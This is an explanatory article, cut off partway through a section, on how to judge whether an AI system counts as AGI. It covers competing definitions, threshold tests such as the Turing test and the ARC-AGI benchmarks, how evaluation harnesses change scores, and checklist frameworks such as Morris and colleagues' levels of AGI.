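# How to decide whether an AI system is AGI: single tests, lists of criteria and informed judgement

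## What does it mean to say that a system is AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a chess engine or a spelling checker, which does one kind of task, sometimes far better than any person, and can do little else. Researchers and companies agree on that rough contrast, but they differ over which abilities count, how good a system has to be at them, which people it has to match and whether it needs a body. Two people can therefore read the same test results and disagree on whether the system is AGI, without either being mistaken about the system.

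### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technologies would affect military planning. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes his definition. Gubrud meant AI systems that at least equal the human brain "in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

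Today's use of the term "AGI" goes back to a book title. In the early 2000s the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was co-editing a collection of papers with the working title "Real AI". He dropped that title because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", he explains in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He e-mailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he did not love the phrase but found nothing better, and that he heard of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001.

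The term "AGI" was coined to name a kind of ability that a collection of separate skills does not provide. MIRI's *What is AGI?*, an explainer from 2013, illustrates this with an imaginary "Kludge AI", which a team builds by combining the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. It would lack general intelligence because it could not necessarily apply what it learned in one field to another, or handle a problem its builders had not foreseen.

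### The main definitions

In its charter, OpenAI uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on economic performance and sets a very high bar, since no single person outperforms others at most jobs. Morris and colleagues, who date the charter to 2018, see an advantage in using economic value as a yardstick. But they object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price, and that a capable system might produce no economic value for legal or social reasons. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither economic work nor autonomy.

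Google DeepMind's researchers define AGI by comparison with the human mind instead of the labour market, and they look for human-level performance across the whole range of cognitive abilities, with no large gaps. Legg early on described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues developed this into a series of levels. The level they call "Competent AGI", which they think fits many earlier definitions best, requires a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The system must be able to learn new skills, but it need not perform physical tasks. Burnell and colleagues give no one-line definition, but list ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, in which an AGI should be able to match people. They propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults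 who have finished secondary school.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a more specific human comparison. For them, an AI counts as AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least equal to those of a well-educated adult. They mean one such adult, and explicitly exclude the combined expertise of all of them. They also reject economic measures, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. An AGI must meet their standard across the whole range of abilities at once. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues examined fall short of even this fairly modest standard, because great knowledge does not make up for missing memory.

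*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence rather than AGI, but its definition has shaped how many people test for AGI. François Chollet, then at Google, takes a system's intelligence to be its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for its built-in knowledge (its "priors"), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Skill alone proves little on this view, because developers with unlimited training data can produce as much of it as they like. We infer general intelligence when a person plays chess well, since nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it, but we can't infer the same from a chess program's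 skill. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could act on, and he does not claim that his is the only true one.

These differences affect which systems count as AGI. A system might draft contracts, write code and plan budgets better than the people who now do that work, yet retain nothing from one day to the next. It would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter if it could do these tasks on its own and such tasks made up most economically valuable work. It would fail the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, who count the long-term storage of new memories as one of ten core abilities. Judging it by Chollet's definition would require knowing how much data the developers had used to produce its skills.

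Morris and colleagues place other people's definitions of AGI on their own performance scale, and the results vary widely. One definition matches the "Emerging" level, where a system is about as good as an unskilled human. Legg's matches "Competent", at the median of skilled adults, and OpenAI's comes closest to "Exceptional", at the 99th percentile. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a still stricter sample definition, which requires a system to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Much of the disagreement is thus about which humans a system should be compared with.

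### Definition, criterion and test

Medicine distinguishes between definitions, criteria and tests, and the same distinction is useful for AGI. Diabetes is defined as a disease in which the body fails to control the sugar in its blood. A doctor who knows this definition knows what the word means, but not how to find out whether a patient has the disease. A criterion is a statement of what must be true of the patient, for instance that blood sugar has averaged above a certain level in recent months. A test is a procedure that gives a result. The common HbA1c test measures how much sugar has attached to the haemoglobin in red blood cells, and doctors usually read 6.5% or more as a sign of diabetes.

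For AGI, the definition might be "as capable as a well-educated adult". One criterion might then be that the system retains what it has learned, and a test of that criterion might be to give it a story on Monday and ask for the gist on Thursday. An argument about AGI can go wrong at any of these three layers, and people who seem to disagree about a test score often disagree about the definition instead.

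Getting from the first layer to the last is called operationalisation, which means turning a concept into something measurable. It always involves choices. Morris and colleagues note that Legg's description doesn't specify which tasks or which people he had in mind. MIRI's explainer gives an example from Nils Nilsson, a founder of the field, who suggested that human-level AI should be able to do the jobs people do. To measure that, someone might list economically important jobs, write a vocational exam for each and record the machine's marks. They would have to choose which jobs to list, what the exams cover and where the pass mark lies, none of which was part of the original idea.

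A test that comes out of this process may still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. The HbA1c test is less valid in patients with certain anaemias, because their red cells die early, so sugar has less time to build up and the reading comes out too low. Burnell and colleagues give the example of testing an AI system's memory for historical events while letting it search the internet. An excellent score would then reflect the system's skill at searching. Leaked questions also reduce validity, because a system trained on the answers can score well without having the ability being tested.

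Doctors could check the blood-sugar cut-off for diabetes against an independent harm, because eye damage becomes much more common above it. AI researchers have no agreed outcome against which to check a cut-off for AGI. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers have yet to show how scores on the ten faculties in their framework relate to performance in real work.

A condition for AGI is necessary if no system can be AGI without meeting it, and sufficient if every system that meets it is AGI. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for an AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not AGI, but it is unclear whether passing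 all of them would show that it is. The claim about failure is also open to dispute, because cooking needs a robot body and many definitions of AGI do not require one.

Meeting the necessary conditions for AGI may not be sufficient, so it is easier to defend the claim that a system is not AGI than the claim that it is. Burnell and colleagues are confident that a system that lags behind humans in any of the ten faculties they list does not match human generality. But they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions about a system in the 99th percentile on all ten.

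### Three ways of deciding

A threshold test is a single procedure with a pass mark, and its supporters hold that any system that passes is AGI. The best-known ancestor of these tests is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In the later "coffee test", a robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the coffee machine and the coffee, and make a cup. Such tests are easy to understand, and anyone can see whether a system has passed. But they work only if passing is sufficient for AGI, and people have misjudged that kind of claim before. In 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring humanity "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Programs passed that mark in the 1990s but could still only play chess.

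With a capability checklist, the evaluator fixes a list of abilities in advance, scores each one separately and applies a rule that turns the scores into a verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten equally weighted abilities and add the results into a percentage, where 100% means AGI. A checklist makes it harder for one exceptional skill to determine the verdict, but the evaluator must also choose how to combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% on their checklist with zero for storing memories, and would in practice have a kind of amnesia.

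In open-ended judgement, informed people weigh whatever evidence they have and state a conclusion, without a fixed test or pass mark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig used this approach in 2023 to argue that the leading large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) were already AGI. They cited the range of topics, tasks and languages the models could handle and the models' ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues weighed much the same evidence and disagreed, arguing that a system that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct has breadth without enough performance. People using open-ended judgement can consider evidence that no test designer foresaw. Chollet criticises the approach, at least in the form of the Turing test, because he thinks it leaves the problem to unreliable judges who have no clear definition of their own.

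### Why a verdict matters

AGI needs a clear definition because people have tied decisions to it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft, its commercial partner, have considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a criterion that makes little sense outside a contract. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are also hard to interpret unless the forecaster says what would count. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a full score on their list was unlikely within a year, which is a prediction others could check.

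The term AGI is just as vague for investors and governments, who have more at stake. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), who heads OpenAI, restates the company's mission that AGI should benefit everyone, but he does not define AGI. He defends the company's purchases of computing power, which are huge relative to its revenue, as following from a belief in universal prosperity. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, discusses a race towards AGI as a matter between states.

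OpenAI's charter contains perhaps the clearest example of a promise that depends on what "AGI" means. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and estimating that chance requires first deciding what counts as AGI.

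## Can one test settle the matter?

Researchers have proposed many threshold tests for human-level AI. Systems have now passed the oldest of them and scored almost 100% on one of the newest. The people running those two tests did not claim that the systems were AGI.

### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing designed his test to avoid defining thinking. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with the question "Can machines think?" Turing remarks that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use those words, we could find it with an opinion poll, which he considers absurd. He replaces the question with a game.

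In Turing's game, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with them, and has to work out which is which. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which brings the game close to what people now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator talks to a human and a machine and tries to tell which is the human.

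Typing keeps voice, looks and strength out of the comparison, and the interrogator can raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchanges, the machine declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764. Its answer, 105621, is a hundred too low. Turing does not comment on the slip, but a machine that always added instantly and correctly would be easy to spot.

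Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines, since a machine could lose because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well. He therefore treated good play as sufficient, but not necessary, for what he wanted to know. He also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Many people have since read this prediction as a pass mark of fooling interrogators at least 30% of the time.

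### Tests based on work and everyday tasks

Nils Nilsson wanted to replace Turing's game with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his 2005 proposal, under which AI programs pass if they can perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. In a set of lecture slides, Nilsson lists sample jobs, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. A pass would show human-level intelligence in a fairly literal sense, since the machine could do what people do for a living. But Nilsson also suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do, which turns his test into a checklist of capabilities with one item per job.

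Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test, which is to make coffee in a randomly chosen home. Foresight Institute treats it as a special case of Nilsson's test and as a sign of competence with tools. That is a more modest claim than saying the test shows general intelligence. A robot that could find its way around any kitchen would have solved hard problems of vision and movement, but it might be unable to explain a bus timetable.

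Ben Goertzel's "robot college student" test is much broader. Goertzel would accept a robot as human-level AGI if it enrolled at a university, took classes in the same way as human students and earned a degree. The degree takes several years and covers many subjects, and the robot would have to learn most of the material along the way.

We infer much more from a degree, or any other human exam, than it covers, which makes it difficult to use as a test for AGI. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that the designers of human tests take for granted that the people sitting them share the basic features of human intelligence. An employer who hires a law graduate doesn't check whether she can remember last week's meeting or notice that a client is upset, because nearly everyone who can pass the bar exam can do both. A machine might pass the exam without being able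 to do either.

In January 2026, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, combined parts of these ideas in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). He complains that AGI has become a term of hype and that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect it. In his "Turing-AGI test", a machine or a skilled professional works at a computer with internet access. A judge sets several days of work, such as training for a call-centre job and then taking calls, with feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human. Ng keeps Turing's judge, who is free to choose the tasks, but the machine no longer has to pretend to be a person. He drops Wozniak's robot body, so the test covers remote work but not physical jobs such as roofing.

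### Why people want a single test

The main attraction of a threshold test is that everyone can see the result. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people argued about what the victory meant, but anyone could tell who had won. It would be just as easy to tell whether a robot had graduated from university. If both sides of an argument accept a test beforehand, the loser will also find it hard to explain the result away.

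Another advantage of Turing's approach is that the interrogator only has to hold a conversation, and needs no list of the parts of intelligence or view on how they fit together. Anyone who draws up a checklist has to decide whether, say, memory and attention are separate abilities and how much each should count. Psychologists have argued about such questions for a century.

Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, thinks a good test should help AI researchers make progress. He finds that Turing's test has some of the qualities this requires but also a serious defect, because it offers no series of smaller steps. A team whose program fools one interrogator in twenty learns little about what to fix. Cohen also finds it odd that some critics think the test sent the field in the wrong direction, yet effectively ask for a more demanding one when they complain that it focuses too much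 on language and behaviour and too little on the physical world.

More demanding tests are slower and more expensive to run. A Turing test takes five minutes, Ng's takes days and Goertzel's takes years. Nilsson's would involve a large part of the economy. People are therefore least likely to carry out the most convincing tests in full, and most actual results come from short ones.

### GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test

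Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the experiment Turing had described, with modern controls. They registered their plan in advance, assigned participants at random, and ran the test twice with separate groups. Each interrogator held two five-minute text conversations at the same time, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and then judged which one was human. Interrogators who could not tell the two apart would pick the AI system as the human about half the time.

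Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's newest models, to be the human in 73% of its rounds against a real person. They judged Meta's LLaMa-3.1 to be the human in 56% of its rounds, which was not significantly different from chance. Jones and Bergen had told both models to adopt a humanlike persona. They call the results the first empirical evidence that any artificial system passes a standard three-party Turing test. An earlier paper on GPT-4, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), had used a simpler version in which the interrogator had one partner at a time.

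Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. Against GPT-4.5 they were right 27% of the time, far below his figure.

The other two systems in the study help explain why few people concluded that GPT-4.5 was AGI. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, follows a short script and mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. GPT-4o is a large language model that could write working code and discuss most subjects in dozens of languages. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21% of the time. If the test measured general ability, GPT-4o should have been far ahead. ELIZA also came close to meeting Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right 70% of the time, since they identified it correctly in 77% of rounds.

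The test seems to have measured how well a system could play an ordinary person in a short chat. GPT-4.5 had instructions to do so and was very good at it. Jones and Bergen expect this ability to have social and economic effects, since fraudsters and employers could both use a machine that passes for human. But five minutes of small talk gives an interrogator little chance to find out whether the other party can learn a new job or carry a plan through. A longer test with expert interrogators would be harder to pass, but many researchers have given up on the format instead of calling for one, and IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes the Turing test as "defunct".

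### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet set out to build a test that a system could not pass by conversing fluently or recalling stored knowledge. He published the first version, ARC-AGI, in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC-AGI is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes each task as a set of coloured grids, at most 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The solver typically sees two to six pairs of grids, where an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that shapes fall as if under gravity, or that everything except the largest shape disappears. The solver must then apply the same rule to a new grid. The rule changes with every task, so memorising old rules should not help much.

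People find most of these tasks easy. Two testers who tried the hidden tasks of version 1 scored 97% and 98%. AI systems did badly for years, and the best entry in the first public contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 98.5%. Version 1 is therefore saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them.

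ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that now runs the series, released version 2 in March 2025 with the same kind of grid but harder rules. Language models without a reasoning stage scored 0%, and those with one scored in single digits. eWeek lists 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.3% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. To check that people could do the tasks, the foundation tested more than 400 people in person in San Diego, according to AI Engineer (2025), a write-up of a talk by ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt. At least two people solved each task, though no one person necessarily solved them all.

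*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the foundation's 2025 contest and that the best scored 24% on the hidden tasks. Contest entries have to run on limited hardware, and large commercial models soon did much better. In February 2026 Google reported a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

Version 3 of ARC-AGI, from March 2026, replaced the single puzzles with games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step a system gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of actions it may take. It gets no rules, list of objects or stated goal. Over several levels of each game, it has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

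The scoring in version 3 is also new. ARC Prize had roughly 500 members of the public play the games, none of them chosen for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Trying things until something works therefore lowers the score, which fits Chollet's definition.

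When ARC Prize (2026) announced version 3, it reported that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. Zeng and colleagues give 0.51% as the best verified AI score at launch, which is still close to zero. People could solve all of the games, but a typical person did not score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the published records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

### One model, two scores

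By July 2026 the best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only 7.8% on version 3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that passes the model the game screens and returns its moves. Models like Sol reason privately before each move, but ARC Prize's harness deleted that reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness kept a record of moves and brief notes, but dropped the oldest part once the record passed 175,000 characters.

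OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. They report 95.35% for Sol on the same games, and about 99% for a pair of Anthropic's Claude models. ARC Prize has not verified these results, and they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. Even so, the same model scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games, depending on the software around it.

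When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and published both results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a "Standard" harness, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The "Provider Adapter" harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize ran both on unpublished, "semi-private" games, at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

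| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

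Astra's headline scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, are its best results with each. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly matters. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, notes that Astra with reasoning set to "none" in that harness beat Astra at full reasoning in the Standard one by 34 points. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had itself printed. Sol got its score in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement in about two months.

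Which score should count depends on the question. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because all of them play under the same conditions, and adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. This is partly reasonable, since a person who had to rely on written notes would soon learn to write good ones. But the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and taking that ability away from a model makes the comparison with people less fair. The Provider Adapter provides the sort of memory that Astra's users get anyway and contains nothing specific to these games, so 99.9% seems the better measure of what Astra can do. Schema is a harder case because its designers supplied a method for solving unfamiliar games and deserve part of the credit.

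Astra finished the games efficiently whichever harness it used. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize admits it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. In OpenAI's announcement, Kamradt says Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

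The last three words of that remark matter, because ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched version 3, it said that a saturated benchmark would not be proof of AGI. Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format, their rules never change or involve chance, and each has a definite end. Much of life, such as starting a business or bringing up a child, has no fixed set of moves and no final level. One could add that counting actions measures how much practice a system needed within a game, but not how many similar games its developer used in training.

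### How much a pass should change our minds

A little arithmetic shows what a pass on any threshold test is worth. Suppose we test 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are general and 900 are narrow. These numbers are invented, as are the ones that follow. Before the test, then, the probability that any given system is general is 10%. Suppose also that 95% of general systems pass and only 2% of narrow ones do. We would see 95 passes from general systems and 18 from narrow ones. Of the 113 systems that pass, 95 are general, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to about 84%:

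P(general | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.095 / 0.113 ≈ 0.84

If somebody finds a trick that lets half of the narrow systems pass, the general systems still produce 95 passes, but the narrow ones produce 450. The probability that a passing system is general is then only 95 out of 545, or about 17%. A pass is now very weak evidence of generality, even though the test and the general systems are unchanged, because so many narrow systems can pass.

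With the first set of numbers, 5 general systems and 882 narrow ones fail, so the probability that a failing system is general is about 0.6%. This is why it is much easier to argue that a system is not AGI. But the argument assumes that general systems nearly always pass, and the trouble with the ARC-AGI-3 harness shows how this assumption can be wrong. If a bad harness made half of all general systems fail, the probability that a failing system is general would be about 5%, nine or ten times as high.

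The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends mostly on how often narrow systems pass, which people can only find out by building narrow systems and testing them. Cognizant did roughly this for ARC-AGI-1. Its researchers trained a small model only on ARC data. The model had 75 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while large language models have billions or more. Training and testing took a little over four hours on a single chip. The model can't hold a conversation or add two numbers, but it solved about 76% of the public tasks, matching o3's 2024 score on hidden ones. This is the company's own result, and public tasks may be easier to prepare for, but it suggests that a score of 76% on version 1 is weak evidence of generality. On version 2, the same approach solved only about 17% of tasks, or 22% with eight models working together, so a high score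 there would still be some evidence of generality.

Passing a harder second test can make up for the weaker evidence from the first. If the probability that a system is AGI is 17% after it passes the compromised test, and it then passes a new test with the original rates of 95% and 2%, the probability rises to about 91%. But the second pass adds little if narrow systems can use the same trick to pass both tests.

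### When is it fair to change the test?

People who work on AI have long complained that whenever a machine does something that was supposed to require intelligence, such as playing chess or holding a conversation, sceptics say it didn't require intelligence after all. This is often called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If sceptics always respond this way, no result could count against their view.

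The complaint is sometimes right, but there can be good reason to change one's mind about a test. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay that proposes holding down a job as the new standard, says that "we are learning as much about the question as we are about the answer". The arithmetic above gives an example of such learning. A sceptic who accepted a test in advance, with something like the first set of numbers in mind, should be fairly convinced by a pass. To go back to 17%, they need a reason to think that narrow systems pass more often than they had believed.

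The reason for revising a test also has to be independent of the verdict. It is circular to argue that a test must be too easy because a system that obviously isn't AGI passed it. Chess is a good example of a legitimate revision, because anyone could examine the winning programs and see that they searched through millions of positions. The Turing test is a fairly good example too, because interrogators picked ELIZA as the human slightly more often than GPT-4o, which would be strange if the test measured general ability.

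Producing new evidence is also legitimate. A few months after o3's success on version 1, ARC Prize released version 2, a set of puzzles that people could solve and o3's successors mostly could not. A system as general as a person should not have had that gap, whatever it had scored on version 1, so ARC Prize did not have to show that o3 had cheated.

One objection to this approach is that designers who look for tasks that people find easy and the latest AI finds hard will probably find some, because the two kinds of mind are so different. One could also collect tasks that Astra finds easy and people find hard, but nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence. The best answer is that it matters how hard the designers have to look. Version 1 lasted about five years before a system did well on it, and version 3 lasted less than six months. The foundation had already started on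 version 4 when it launched version 3, and planned a version 5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). If each new version takes more ingenuity to devise and AI does well on it sooner, sceptics should become less confident even though the latest test still shows a gap.

Sceptics who revise a test are evading its result if they reject the test only after a system has passed it, offer no new finding about how narrow systems could pass, and won't say what result would convince them instead. ARC Prize did none of this with Astra, since it had said in March that saturation would not prove AGI. Enthusiasts can also cheat, by waiting for the results and then quoting whichever harness gave the higher score, or by comparing scores from different harnesses.

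Raising the standard above what ordinary people can do is also evasion. ARC Prize says that its next benchmarks might cover open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself. Both would be useful to measure, but they would be a departure for a series built on tasks that members of the public can solve in an afternoon. Most adults have never invented anything important or improved the design of a neural network, so failing at either would not show that a system was less general than they are.

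## How do lists of criteria work, and how do they reach a verdict?

A narrow program may pass a single test with one trick, so some researchers instead score systems on a list of abilities, where such a program would need many tricks to do well. The difficulty is then turning those scores into one verdict.

### From one test to a list

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, complained in 1973 that psychologists were studying the mind one small effect at a time. He later set out conditions that a theory of the whole mind would have to satisfy. In *The Newell Test for a Theory of Cognition* (2003), John Anderson and Christian Lebiere turned these into twelve criteria, such as explaining how people behave flexibly, respond in real time, use language and learn from experience. They graded two theories on each criterion, using a five-step scale from "best" to "worst". One was Anderson's own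 theory, ACT-R, and the other was classical connectionism, which models thought as activity in a network of simple units. Both had strengths and serious gaps, and the grades were more useful for finding the gaps than for deciding which theory was better.

The Newell test is for theories, but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), by Sam Adams, Ben Goertzel and ten colleagues, gives a similar list for machines. Often called the AGI roadmap, it lists fourteen areas of competence, including perception, memory, planning, emotion and social interaction. It also proposes several settings in which to observe them, such as a preschool, a range of unfamiliar video games and the stranger's kitchen of Wozniak's coffee test. The coffee test works better as one of several, because the other settings can cover what it leaves out. The roadmap was a guide for research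 and had no pass mark.

### A grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues came closer to a verdict with their levels of AGI, which form a grid. The rows are six levels of performance. There are only two columns for generality, narrow and general. This is roughly how they filled in the grid in 2023:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
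| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | online workers doing small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
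| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to people who already have the skill, so an evaluator would compare a system's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To place a system in the grid, the evaluator finds its level on each task and then takes the level it reaches on most of them. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 to be "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. The label is unfortunate because it contains the word "AGI", which Morris and colleagues think most people use to mean level 2.

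The verdict depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system performs at the 90th percentile on 60% of tasks and at the 20th percentile on the rest. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means nine tasks in ten, the same system drops two levels to Emerging. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too and we still consider them generally intelligent. They leave the exact share to later research, along with the list of tasks and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. The grid therefore can't yet produce a verdict, though it provides the terms for one.

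In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees, and that to forecast a system's effects we need to know how general it is. They propose a scale from G.0, for a system that can do nothing, to G.5, for one that can do every human cognitive task. AlphaGo is at G.1 because it plays Go and can't transfer its skill even to closely related games. Waymo's self-driving cars are at G.2 because driving involves several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 is at G.3, which covers several domains that draw on different abilities. G.4 requires a majority of human cognitive domains.

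This criticism is fair to the two columns, which would put AlphaGo and a self-driving car together, but less fair to the idea behind them. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and that range can be wider or narrower. The finer scale is also hard to apply near the top, where the dispute about AGI takes place. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools the same G.3 rating as ChatGPT-3.5, although they rate it higher on the complexity of the goals it can pursue. To decide whether a later model had reached G.4, someone would need to divide human thinking into domains and count them.

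### Ten domains and a percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues took their domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed this theory by giving many people many mental tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who recall strings of digits well also tend to recall strings of words well, for example, that is a reason to group the two skills under one ability. More than a century of this statistical method, called factor analysis, has produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time have drawn on the theory since about 2000.

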